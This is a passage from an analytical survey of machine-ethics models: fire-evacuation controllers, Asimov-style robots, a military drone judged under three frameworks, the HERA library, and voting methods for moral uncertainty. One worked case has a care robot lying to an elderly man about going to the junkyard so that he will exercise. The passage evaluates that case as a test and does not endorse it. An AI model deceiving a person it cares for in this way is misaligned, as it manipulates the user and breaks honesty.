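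The order can also fail when the rules forbid every action. Suppose the train has stopped beside a live electric rail that nobody can switch off. One rule forbids opening the doors there, another forbids keeping passengers on a burning train, and the rule against locking the coach still applies. The controller now looks for the least harmful action, but Trentesaux and Karnouskos don't specify whether the broken rules still count. If they don't, the controller may lock the two passengers in, although a moment earlier the rule against doing so was absolute. Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest using formal methods, which are mathematical checks on software, to ensure the rules allow at least one action in every situation on the list.

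Neither fire example involves a hard conflict between ethical frameworks. The train can't obey all three stopping rules at once, but the controller treats them as permitted options, and all three are meant to save passengers. With a perfect forecast, the controller would know where to stop, so the difficulty is missing information rather than a moral dilemma. Trentesaux and Karnouskos say counting casualties is the easy case because societies agree on minimising deaths. They expect harder cases where cultures disagree about what matters.

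### What a casualty count leaves out

The factory's totals don't show which workers die. Sending everyone west reduces the deaths from nine to five, but at least two very different stories fit those numbers:

| Workers who | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| die with or without directions | 5 | 0 |
| die only without directions | 4 | 9 |
| die only if sent west | 0 | 5 |
| survive either way | 28 | 23 |

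In story A, the directions save four people and harm nobody. In story B, they save nine people but send five others to their deaths, who may have been next to a door they could have used. Both stories have four fewer deaths overall, so a consequentialist who cares only about the number of deaths would judge them equal. Someone who believes that a factory must never direct a worker into danger would accept the directions in story A and reject them in story B.

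The count also ignores injuries, because the simulation treats each person as either dead or unharmed. Suppose that stopping at the end of the tunnel left 40 survivors badly burned, while stopping 300 metres further on left none. The controller would still choose the end of the tunnel, because six people would die there instead of seven. Liu (2025), in *Ethics in Smart Manufacturing*, presents a similar model of a factory fire, in which breaking a rule against injuring workers has a severity of 3 and breaking a rule against letting them die has a severity of 10. If we applied those weights to each passenger, the end of the tunnel would score 180 and the further stop 70, so the train should go on. We would then have to justify treating ten injuries as equal to three deaths.

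The count also leaves out firefighters and other people near the tunnel, since it covers only the 90 passengers. A stopping place that is slightly safer for the passengers may be much more dangerous for the firefighters who have to reach them.

The factory's controller also has to track where workers are. Trentesaux and Karnouskos recognise the paradox that acting ethically in a fire requires detailed monitoring that threatens people's privacy. This is a case of ethical dissonance because the tracking continues on every shift, even if there is never a fire.

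### How much the simulations prove

Trentesaux and Karnouskos conclude that leaving out ethical mechanisms may lead to worse results, citing 84 people saved instead of 63 on the train and 32 instead of 28 in the factory. However, the controller could not have done worse than the baseline in these tests, because it picks the option with the fewest simulated casualties and the baseline is one of the options. This would be true even if the model of the fire were completely wrong. A fairer test would let the controller choose with its own twin and then judge the choice with a more realistic simulation or an evacuation drill.

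The paper also reports only one simulation for each option. The difference between six and seven casualties on the train could easily have disappeared if a few passengers had been sitting elsewhere.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn readers not to take the figures literally. They wanted to show how a controller could use a digital twin, and they describe their fire model as simple and unrealistic. A simulated person dies when the temperature passes a threshold, so smoke alone doesn't kill anyone, although the paper gives choking as a reason not to stop in a tunnel. The simulated people simply react to their surroundings, and real passengers may behave less predictably. According to the European Commission regulation, a stop of more than ten minutes in a tunnel can lead to panic and an uncontrolled evacuation even without a fire.

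The factory simulation also assumes that every worker follows the directions. If half of them ignored the directions and fared as well as they would have without them, the expected number of deaths would rise from five to seven, still fewer than the nine expected with no directions. Wrong directions are more dangerous than ignored ones, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos note that a faulty sensor could lead the controller to give them. On their figures, sending everyone west saves four lives compared with giving no directions, while sending everyone east adds sixteen deaths. If the controller wrongly chose east in more than one such fire in five, and west the rest of the time, an ordinary alarm would result in fewer deaths on average.

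They also list several practical problems. The controller has to finish its simulations while the fire is spreading and keep updating them as the situation changes. Several systems may also have to coordinate, since the best decision for one may make things worse for another. They think handing control to a person in an emergency doesn't solve these problems, because people may react too slowly or misjudge the situation.

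### A robot that ranks outcomes

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested a related idea on physical robots. They added an "Ethical Layer" to a small humanoid robot and used a second robot to stand in for a human. Both robots moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two tables, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. About once a second, the ethical robot simulated several moves, such as walking to a table or stepping into the "human's" path, and scored the results.

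The scoring follows the Three Laws of Robotics by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The human's safety comes first, then obedience to the human, and then the robot's own safety. Vanderelst and Winfield used the laws only to demonstrate the method, and they tested the order in four experiments:

1. With no orders and no human in danger, the robot avoided the dangerous table.
2. When the "human" ordered it to go there, it went.
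3. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the robot blocked the way, although this put the robot itself at risk.
4. When the "human" walked towards the danger after ordering the robot to go elsewhere, the robot blocked the way first and then carried out the order.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos rank frameworks, with rules above consequences. Vanderelst and Winfield rank outcomes within a single consequentialist calculation, and treat obeying an order as one of those outcomes. Their ranking still needs a cut-off, because otherwise the robot might ignore every order to make a human very slightly safer. They calculate the human's safety as 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the distance from the danger in metres. The human's safety takes priority when this score is 0.75 or less, which means within about 36 centimetres of the danger. Beyond that distance, the robot should consider its orders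 and its own safety instead. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers in the formula arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

These experiments used real machines, but the "human" was easy to stop. It moved more slowly than the ethical robot and stopped whenever the two came within half a metre of each other, whereas a person could have walked around the robot.

The designer's choice of score matters in both systems. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that building ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build. If someone changed the factory controller to maximize casualties instead of minimizing them, it would use the same twin to send everyone to the east exit.

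### Work since 2021

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend Trentesaux and Karnouskos's controller directly, but several projects develop similar ideas. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines continuous risk estimates with rule checks for robot arms. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises earlier designs for judging only single actions or short plans. It proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time and keeping an auditable running total of its deviations ("mechanical guilt"). Such a total might reveal when decisions that look acceptable individually add up to a serious problem.

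Liu is working on "digital ethical twins", which would build ethical reasoning into the twin. A transport robot with one might take a longer route through a factory to avoid passing near workers. A related thesis proposal, *Towards the Formal Verification of Ethical Decision-Making in Digital Ethical Twins*, would use model checking, a method that automatically tests whether a model of a system meets given requirements. According to the proposal, researchers have often applied such checks only to "toy examples", including in a 2023 study by Liu and a colleague.

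Trentesaux now coordinates ETHICS40, a 42-month project that began in March 2024 with funding from the French research agency ANR. According to ANR's *Ethical risks management in Industry 4.0*, the team is developing software with the bearing manufacturer NTN Europe to help people identify and manage ethical risks in factories. The company will test the software in-house, which may show how managers handle these conflicts without the time pressure of a fire.

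## A drone whose options are judged under three frameworks

The controller on the burning train applies its rules before its forecast, so nobody sees how each framework alone would judge the same option. *Embedded ethics* (2018), by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier of the French aerospace research centre ONERA, presents a formal model that tests every option under three frameworks separately and reports the verdicts without combining them. The paper's main example is a thought experiment about a military drone.

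A drone's mission is to destroy an enemy missile launcher that is preparing to attack an allied ammunition factory. Before it can do so, a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile with its own body, which saves the civilians but leaves the launcher free to attack the factory. Or it can destroy the launcher while the missile hits the shed.

### States, decisions and consequences

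The model describes the world as a list of facts, each with two opposite values. A decision is anything the machine chooses to do, including doing nothing. Each decision leads to an event, such as the missile hitting the drone, which changes the state of the world.

| Fact | At the start | If the drone blocks the missile | If the drone attacks the launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | safe | safe | harmed |
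| Drone | intact | destroyed | intact |
| Launcher | working | working | destroyed |
| Factory | safe | threatened | safe |

Bonnemains and colleagues separate decisions from events so that they can judge a machine for letting something happen. The drone that attacks the launcher doesn't fire on the civilians, but it lets the missile land near them. The model also assumes that the drone knows all its options and exactly what each will cause, and that all human lives count equally.

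### The three tests

Each test returns one of three verdicts on a decision: acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

**The utilitarian test** applies a form of consequentialism that aims for the most good and the least harm. It splits the facts that follow from each option into good and bad ones. Option A beats option B if

Good(A) ≻ Good(B) and Bad(A) ≻ Bad(B),

where ≻ means "is preferable to". The winner is acceptable and the loser unacceptable. If neither option wins both comparisons, both are undetermined.

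Designers can sort facts into fields, such as "humans" and "goods", and rank the fields. If "humans" ranks higher, any good fact about humans outranks any good fact about goods. The test doesn't add up numbers, because a factory and a human life have no obvious common unit.

**The deontological test** depends only on the decision itself. The designer labels each decision good, neutral or bad, and only the bad ones fail.

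**The double-effect test** has three rules. The decision must pass the deontological test, no bad fact may be a means to a good one, and the bad facts must be proportional to the good ones. A bad fact is proportional to a good fact if it is less important or about as important. The model leaves out the doctrine's condition about intention because it assumes the machine never intends anything bad.

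Because an option usually has several good and bad facts, the model also needs a way to compare whole sets. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two. Applied to proportionality, they work like this:

- **EachForOne** asks whether every harm has at least one benefit important enough to justify it.
- **OneForEach** asks whether every benefit is important enough to justify at least one of the harms.

### The verdicts on the drone

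| Option | Utilitarian, fields not ranked | Utilitarian, humans above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | undetermined | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Attack the launcher | undetermined | unacceptable | acceptable | acceptable (EachForOne) or unacceptable (OneForEach) |

The utilitarian test cannot compare the civilians with the drone and the factory without a ranking of fields. Once humans rank above goods, blocking the missile is the better option in both comparisons. The deontological test gives a verdict but doesn't help choose between the two decisions, because Bonnemains and colleagues label both good.

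The double-effect test rejects blocking the missile because, in the model, the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Attacking the launcher passes the same rule, since harming the civilians does nothing to protect the factory. Whether that harm is proportional depends on the method of comparison. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that it is proportional to keeping the factory safe, which is enough for EachForOne. It isn't proportional to keeping the drone intact, so attacking the launcher fails under OneForEach.

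### Changing one input

Anyone who accepts the inputs can check these verdicts line by line, but the inputs are harder to agree on. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a formal model at least shows where the subjective judgements enter.

The drone's destruction looks like a side effect, despite the claim that it is a means. The farmer's death at the dam was a side effect because the plan would have worked without it. Similarly, if the drone stopped the missile and survived, the civilians would be just as safe. If its destruction is treated as a side effect, blocking the missile passes all three double-effect rules under both EachForOne and OneForEach. Blocking is then acceptable under every framework, provided humans rank above goods, and most of the disagreement that the example was meant to illustrate disappears.

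Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that the doctrine of double effect "forbids the sacrifice of oneself", and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. Defenders of the doctrine would probably blame the model for this conclusion, since they often say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and only foresees his own death.

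Ranking humans above goods is also a judgement, and a crude one. Bonnemains and colleagues note that the size of a harm makes no difference under this ranking, so a civilian's sprained ankle outweighs the whole factory. The ranking also treats the factory as an object, although people may work there.

Suppose a thousand people are inside the factory and only one civilian is near the shed. We move the factory into the "humans" field and rank the workers' safety above the civilian's. A utilitarian who counts lives would attack the launcher, but the test returns "undetermined" for both options. Under EachForOne, every benefit of the attack would have to outrank the civilian's safety, and an intact drone doesn't. Under OneForEach, harming the civilian would have to be preferable to every loss that comes from not attacking, including the loss of the drone. Blocking the missile can't be preferred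 either, because it endangers the workers.

OneForEach has a stranger flaw, which is that adding a harm can make an unacceptable decision acceptable. Suppose the attack on the launcher would also crack a farmhouse window. Every benefit of the attack is important enough to justify a cracked window, so the attack now passes the proportionality rule it failed before, although the civilians are no better off. EachForOne avoids this problem but ignores quantity, so one factory could justify harming the civilians beside ten sheds.

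The inputs are also inconsistent. In the utilitarian test, humans always outrank goods, but in the double-effect test, harming civilians counts as proportional to protecting an ammunition factory. If a designer applied the strict ranking to both tests, double effect would rule out the attack as well as the block, leaving the drone with no permissible option.

### HERA and the question of causes

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library that also evaluates an action under several principles. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". A designer lists the possible actions and their consequences, writes an equation for what causes each consequence, and states what the agent intends. The designer also gives actions and consequences numerical values, so HERA's utilitarian principle can permit the option with the highest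 total.

HERA's Pareto principle is more permissive because it forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. HERA's version of double effect includes intention and explicitly defines A as a cause of B if both happen and B would not have happened without A.

Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to three cases. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. In the boat case, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, which would save the other three. In the lying case, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthier.

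| Case | Option | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Divert it | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Trolley | Do nothing | forbidden | not applicable | permitted |
| Boat | Throw the person overboard | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Boat | Do nothing | forbidden | not applicable | forbidden |
| Lie | Tell it | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Lie | Don't tell it | forbidden | not applicable | permitted |

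Double effect forbids the lie because Mr Smith's false belief is a bad means to his good health. It permits throwing the person overboard because, by HERA's definition, the crew don't cause the death of someone who would have drowned with the others anyway, though many people would say they killed him.

The double-effect verdict on doing nothing can depend on how the doctrine is formalized. HERA's table gives no verdict because doing nothing has no direct consequences in its models, although the paper's text also calls doing nothing permissible in the trolley and lying cases. In their 2016 workshop paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier find that double effect forbids doing nothing in the trolley case, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. When the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its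 path, their test rejects both pushing him and doing nothing.

HERA would not settle the argument about the drone either. The drone's destruction counts as a means if the designer writes the equation as "the civilians are safe if the drone is destroyed", but as a side effect if the designer writes "the civilians are safe if the drone blocks the missile". Both equations correctly predict what happens in the example.

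Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar problem in Juno, a new implementation of HERA. They modelled a smart home with a fire at night. People's safety had a value of 10, and having the lights on had a value of −1 because it uses electricity. The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. But people needed light to find their way out, so having the lights on, which counted as slightly bad, was a means to their safety, and the principle of double effect forbade it.

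The designers of Juno could not agree on a solution, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further result of the lights being on, so that the light itself would no longer be a bad means. They also conclude that stakeholders who approve a system's values may agree with every line of a model and still miss the verdict that follows from it. Developers should therefore also check specific requirements, such as that the house always evacuates in a fire.

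### Uncertain values, longer plans and lies

The deontological label is perhaps the weakest input in the drone model, since the designer supplies the answer. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that labels are hard to assign; for instance, reporting someone may be right if the person is a criminal but might have been very wrong in 1945. Two later works replace the label with a test from Kant. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extends HERA with a principle against treating people merely as means, which the software checks against the causal model. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops a logic for Kant's universal-law test of whether everyone could act on the same principle.

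When a robot is unsure what people value, the same evidence can affect its judgments differently under different frameworks. Lindner and colleagues imagine a robot that can either bake a cake or kill three people. It doesn't know whether people value cakes, deaths, both or neither, and considers all four equally likely. After it sees someone praise a cake, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 50% to 80% under double effect. Under the utilitarian principle, its confidence stays at 50%, because killing might still be better, and reaches 80% only after the robot also sees someone condemn a death.

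Machines usually carry out plans with many steps, and a utilitarian test of each step would forbid a temporary loss even if it led to a much larger gain. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore apply the utilitarian test to the final state, while their deontological test still checks every action. They also formalise a principle inspired by Asimov's first law, under which a plan fails if it ends in any harm that another plan would have prevented. No plan passes in the trolley case, and neither of the drone's options would pass, because in both cases each option prevents a harm that the other allows.

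The most recent extension, *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), deals with speech and uses a simplified version of Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, interrogators demand that the prisoner Pablo tell them where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. He first says Madrid, which protects Ramon. Later he says the cemetery, meaning to mislead them again, but Ramon happens to be there and the interrogators' side kills him.

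A consequentialist test based on expected results permits both lies, while one based on actual results permits only the lie about Madrid. The drone model can't capture this distinction because the drone is assumed to foresee everything correctly. In the deontological version, Pablo has a duty not to lie and a duty not to enable murder. If he can't stay silent, these duties together forbid every answer, so this framework produces a dilemma on its own.

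### Explaining a decision and making one

Separate verdicts are useful when a person has time to consider them. Lindner and colleagues built a robot called IMMANUEL that gives its verdict with a reason, such as that lying to Mr Smith would use a bad means. They suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask people for advice when its principles conflict, and report that talking to IMMANUEL helped some people reflect on their own moral views. A care robot can wait for an answer about Mr Smith's exercise, but the drone can't wait for advice because a missile is already in the air.

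The drone's operator could still study the verdicts before a mission, and an investigator could study them afterwards. The investigator might find that the ruling against blocking the missile came from a single line about means. A thesis proposal from the drone team, ONERA's *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, describes a plan to generate justifications for designers and operators and test them with people acting as robot operators. In the drone example, the frameworks disagree about a decision, and a framework gives several decisions the same verdict. According to the proposal, justifications matter most in these two situations.

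These judgments don't determine what the drone should do. If an action must be acceptable under all three frameworks, the drone can neither block the missile nor attack the launcher, but if one framework is enough, it can do either. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks the frameworks so that a machine can choose a plan. Bonnemains and colleagues leave the choice to future work and mention voting as one possibility.

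When humans are ranked above goods, counting approvals gives a two-two tie under EachForOne and a two-to-one win for blocking the missile under OneForEach. The count gives the deontological label extra weight because the double-effect test also uses it. If the designer relabelled the attack as bad, the attack would lose the approval of both frameworks.

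## Simulated trolley agents that let frameworks vote

Counting how many frameworks approve of each of the drone's options ignores how strongly each framework supports or opposes an option. It also gives every framework the same weight, even if the drone's designers find one far more convincing. A method from moral philosophy is meant to correct both faults by using scores instead of verdicts and weighting each framework by how likely it is to be right.

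The philosophical source for this approach is *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), which is about people rather than machines. The book describes Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the nets would do but not how much she owes to distant strangers, so more facts about malaria won't remove her moral uncertainty.

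A person's credence in a framework is how strongly she believes it, as a number between 0 and 1, and her credences add up to 1. A framework's choiceworthiness score for an action measures the strength of the reasons for it under that framework. By default, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the credence-weighted sum of the scores:

EC(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a)

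Here Cᵢ is the credence in framework i, and Wᵢ(a) is the score that framework gives action a. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) repeats two arguments that Kyle Bogosian made in 2017 for taking moral uncertainty seriously when building machines. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together. The second is that with so many rival frameworks, any single one is unlikely to be right.

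### The scale problem

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian framework and 0.4 in a deontological one. Diverting a runaway trolley scores +4 under the first and −1 under the second, and doing nothing scores 0 under both. The sum for diverting is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2,

so the agent diverts the trolley. If we multiply the deontological scores by ten, the sum becomes

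0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.4 − 4 = −1.6,

and the agent does nothing. Yet the deontological framework still ranks the options as before. Only the units have changed, as if someone had switched from centimetres to millimetres. Nobody knows which units are right, because the utilitarian score counts people harmed, while the deontological score measures something like the agent's part in harming them.

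One remedy is to subtract each framework's average score and divide by its spread (the standard deviation).

| Framework | Divert | Do nothing | Average | Spread | Divert, rescaled | Do nothing, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Deontological × 10 | −10 | 0 | −5 | 5 | −1 | +1 |

The sum for diverting is now 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with either version of the deontological scores, so the choice of units no longer matters. But all other information about the size of the scores is lost too, because with only two options, every framework that isn't indifferent gives one +1 and the other −1. If diverting the trolley saved four thousand people instead of four, the utilitarian score would still be +1, and the framework with the higher credence would always determine the choice.

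If the spread is measured over many decisions, the stakes matter again. Suppose the agent meets two kinds of crash equally often, one with two people on the main track and one with ten, and can always divert the trolley towards one person. The utilitarian scores are minus the number of people harmed, and the deontological scores are −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing. Averaging the variance over both crashes and taking the square root gives a utilitarian spread of about 3.2 and a deontological spread of 0.5.

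- In the small crash, the utilitarian case for diverting is 0.6 × 1/3.2 ≈ 0.19, and the deontological case against it is 0.4 × 1/0.5 = 0.8. The agent does nothing.
- In the large crash, the utilitarian case rises to 0.6 × 9/3.2 ≈ 1.69, and the deontological case is still 0.8. The agent diverts the trolley.

The agent would divert the trolley to save ten people if its credence in utilitarianism were above about 42%, but would do so for two people only if that credence were above about 86%. These thresholds depend on which crashes are included in the average. If the agent sometimes faced a crash involving a thousand people, its utilitarian spread would be much larger, so ten people would count for less in its decision.

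### Four trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents that decide in this way. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate score for each framework and put the agent in a small grid, where a trolley moves one square at a time towards X people. During training, X varied between 1 and 10. The agent could walk to a switch in time to divert the trolley, and some versions gave it other choices:

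- In the **classic** problem, one person stands on the side track.
- In the **double** problem, two people stand on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it.
- In the **guard** problem, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man.
- In the **doomsday** problem, the agent can also set off an event that harms a great many people.

| Outcome | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
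|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Divert towards one person (classic, doomsday) | −1 | −1 |
| Divert towards two people (double) | −2 | −1 |
| Push the man (double) | −1 | −4 |
| Set off doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each framework's influence to depend on its credence, not its units, a principle they call "proportional say". They tried two voting methods.

In Nash voting, a separately trained program votes for each framework. Every voter gets the same number of points to use for or against the available actions, and larger votes use more points. The agent multiplies each vote by the credence of its framework, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Lehman and Ecoffet's slides, also titled *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give an example. The voter for a framework with a credence of 20% casts +1 for doing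 nothing and −2 for switching the track, which uses 3 points. The voter for a framework with a credence of 80% casts −0.5 and +1, which uses 1.5. Doing nothing gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2 and switching gets 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent switches the track.

Variance voting stops frameworks from voting strategically, because each framework's vote has to be its own scores, rescaled by their spread across the situations the agent encounters, as in the example of the two crashes. Both methods failed at least one test.

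| Test | Problem | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number of people at risk affect the choice? | Classic | Not in a single decision | Yes |
| Can the agent choose a compromise? | Double | No | Yes |
| Does the choice stay the same when a useless option is added? | Doomsday | Yes | No |

Nash voting failed the first test because the voters had no reason to save points. Each spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the voter with the higher credence won whether two people or ten were on the track. When Ecoffet and Lehman made the voters share one budget between two trolley problems in a row, the voters saved some points if the first crash involved few people, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

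In the double problem, diverting the trolley is the obvious compromise because it harms two people instead of X, and the deontological framework objects to it far less than to pushing the man. Agents using variance voting chose it when the two credences were similar. Under Nash voting, the agent either pushed the man or did nothing, because even a narrow majority could impose its first choice. However, Nash voters trained without knowing which opponent they would face sometimes chose to divert, which suggests that tactical voting contributed to the lack of compromise.

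The weakness of variance voting is that an option no agent ever chooses can still change the decision. Adding the doomsday option made the agent more likely to do nothing in the ordinary crash. Its score of −300 widens the spread of utilitarian scores much more than its −10 widens the deontological spread, so the utilitarian preference for diverting carries less weight. In the example of the two crashes, adding a doomsday button would mean that saving the ten people required a utilitarian credence of about 78% instead of 42%. Designers could delete an option that every framework ranks last, but not one favoured by a framework with even a tiny credence.

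Because the guard problem takes two steps, it can test whether each framework's scores account for later votes, which the arithmetic can't show. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a program values an action by assuming it will also choose the next one. The utilitarian score for lying was therefore too high, because it was based on the agent going on to push the man. The agent often lied to the guard, but the deontological framework then won the vote on pushing, and the trolley hit everyone despite the lie. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training each framework's scores on what the agent would actually do next, after the vote.

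The guard problem is probably the most useful of the four for engineers, since real machines act in many small steps. A reader could work out most of the other results from the scores and the voting rules. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, and some Nash agents never settled on a stable policy. In those cases, they published the plot they thought best represented the stable outcome.

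### No perfect vote

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what any better voting method could achieve. He proved that a method must simply follow one voter if it involves no chance, never picks an option when every voter prefers another, and never changes its choice because of an irrelevant extra option. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, so irrelevant options must sometimes change its choice. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting instead sometimes violates unanimous preferences, but they have no proof.

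Ecoffet and Lehman object to having the agent pick a framework at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and obey it, because a framework with a credence of 0.1% might favour shutting down the internet forever. An agent that picked a thousand times would have a 63% chance of obeying that framework at least once.

### A parliament of frameworks

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining the frameworks as parties in a parliament, although he called this "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, specified some of the rules. Each framework has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates can bargain, trade votes on one issue for votes on another, and propose compromises. They believe that a randomly drawn ballot will decide, so even a large party has reason to make a deal with a small one, but the option with the most votes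 actually wins. Real politicians would eventually notice this deception, but it works here because the delegates are imaginary.

This arrangement could produce the compromise that Nash voting did not. Suppose ten people are on the track in the double problem, and the utilitarians hold 60% of the seats. If every delegate votes for a first choice, there is a 60% chance that the agent pushes the man and a 40% chance that it does nothing. The average score is −4.6 for the utilitarians and −2.4 for the deontologists. Diverting the trolley scores −2 and −1 respectively, so both parties should agree to it. On these scores, diverting benefits both parties whenever the utilitarians have between 25% and 89% of the seats.

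Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a framework that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute rule against eating pork. If she follows her favourite framework, she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would choose lentil curry, which few delegates want most but none strongly opposes.

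Parliaments can also vote in cycles. Suppose three parties of equal size rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A machine that put each pair to a vote as it came up could keep undoing its own decisions. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the only complete solution is to settle every future decision in a single bargain, which would be far too complicated to work out. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses bargaining theory to make the parliamentary idea more precise.

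### Who sets the credences

All of these methods need someone to supply credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of stakeholders, but a survey may measure disagreement rather than uncertainty. If a railway company's managers are each 60% sure of utilitarianism, they are morally uncertain. If 60% of its passengers are certain of utilitarianism and the rest are certain it is false, none of them is uncertain, but the machine receives the same numbers. In the second case, the method shares power among people who disagree, so it needs to be fair to them as well as sensible.

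A designer who relies on a survey still has to make moral choices. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, point out that somebody decides whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Pedestrians have as much at stake as passengers, but a survey of ticket holders would miss many of them. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* tested Borda voting, in which an option earns a point for every option ranked below it, on data from the Moral Machine. The method worked well on average, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the ethical principles, and setting good credences remained "notoriously difficult".

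People may not need to agree on exact credences. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents on many different credences, so a designer can change them later without retraining and plot what the agent would do under each setting. In the two-crash example, a stakeholder with a utilitarian credence of 50% and another with 80% would both divert the trolley to save ten people but not to save two. They would only have to argue about crashes that threaten more than two but fewer than ten people.

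### Scoring an absolute prohibition

Some frameworks hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefit. If such a framework scores pushing the man at minus infinity, any credence in it above zero makes the sum for pushing minus infinity, so even a framework the designer considers almost certainly false determines the choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism. If another framework absolutely forbids letting people die, every option scores minus infinity and the sum can't rank them.

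A large finite number doesn't capture the prohibition either. If pushing the man scores −1,000 and the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, expected choiceworthiness favours pushing him over doing nothing once 668 people are on the track. Choosing a different number wouldn't solve the problem, because Ecoffet and Lehman assume that each framework obeys the standard axioms of rational choice, and one of these implies that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for some gain. Someone who holds an absolute prohibition may refuse any such trade.

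Ecoffet and Lehman mention MacAskill's proposal to use Borda points for frameworks that only rank options. In the double problem with more than two people on the main track, the deontological framework would give 2 points to doing nothing, 1 to diverting and 0 to pushing. The utilitarian framework would give the reverse. With credences of 0.4 in the deontological framework and 0.6 in the utilitarian one, pushing the man wins with 1.2 points, against 1 for diverting and 0.8 for doing nothing, so the agent still breaks the deontological prohibition on pushing.

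Whether this is a fault depends on whose view the method is meant to serve. A committed deontologist would say that the agent has ignored what "never" means. Newberry and Ord could answer that a person who is only 40% confident in a prohibition has no reason to act as if she were certain of it, and that a framework shouldn't gain seats in the parliament because its claims are worded more forcefully. This seems right for a person in doubt, but it is less persuasive to a minority of passengers who have no doubts and have just learned that the train may sacrifice them. A designer who wants to guarantee them an exception has to take the prohibition out of the vote and apply it first, as the controller on the burning train does with its rules.

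### Agents since 2025

The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses stakeholders' rankings of the frameworks, with ties allowed, instead of credences. It looks for the plan least likely to give reason for regret. In a simple example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company may regret making the beauty product instead of trying the research, but it has nothing to regret if the research fails, because it took a reasonable risk.

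The planner's main test is a written case about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 30% chance that exactly one dies and a 10% chance that both die. Taking it reduces the expected number of deaths from 0.84 to 0.5, but it is certainly theft.

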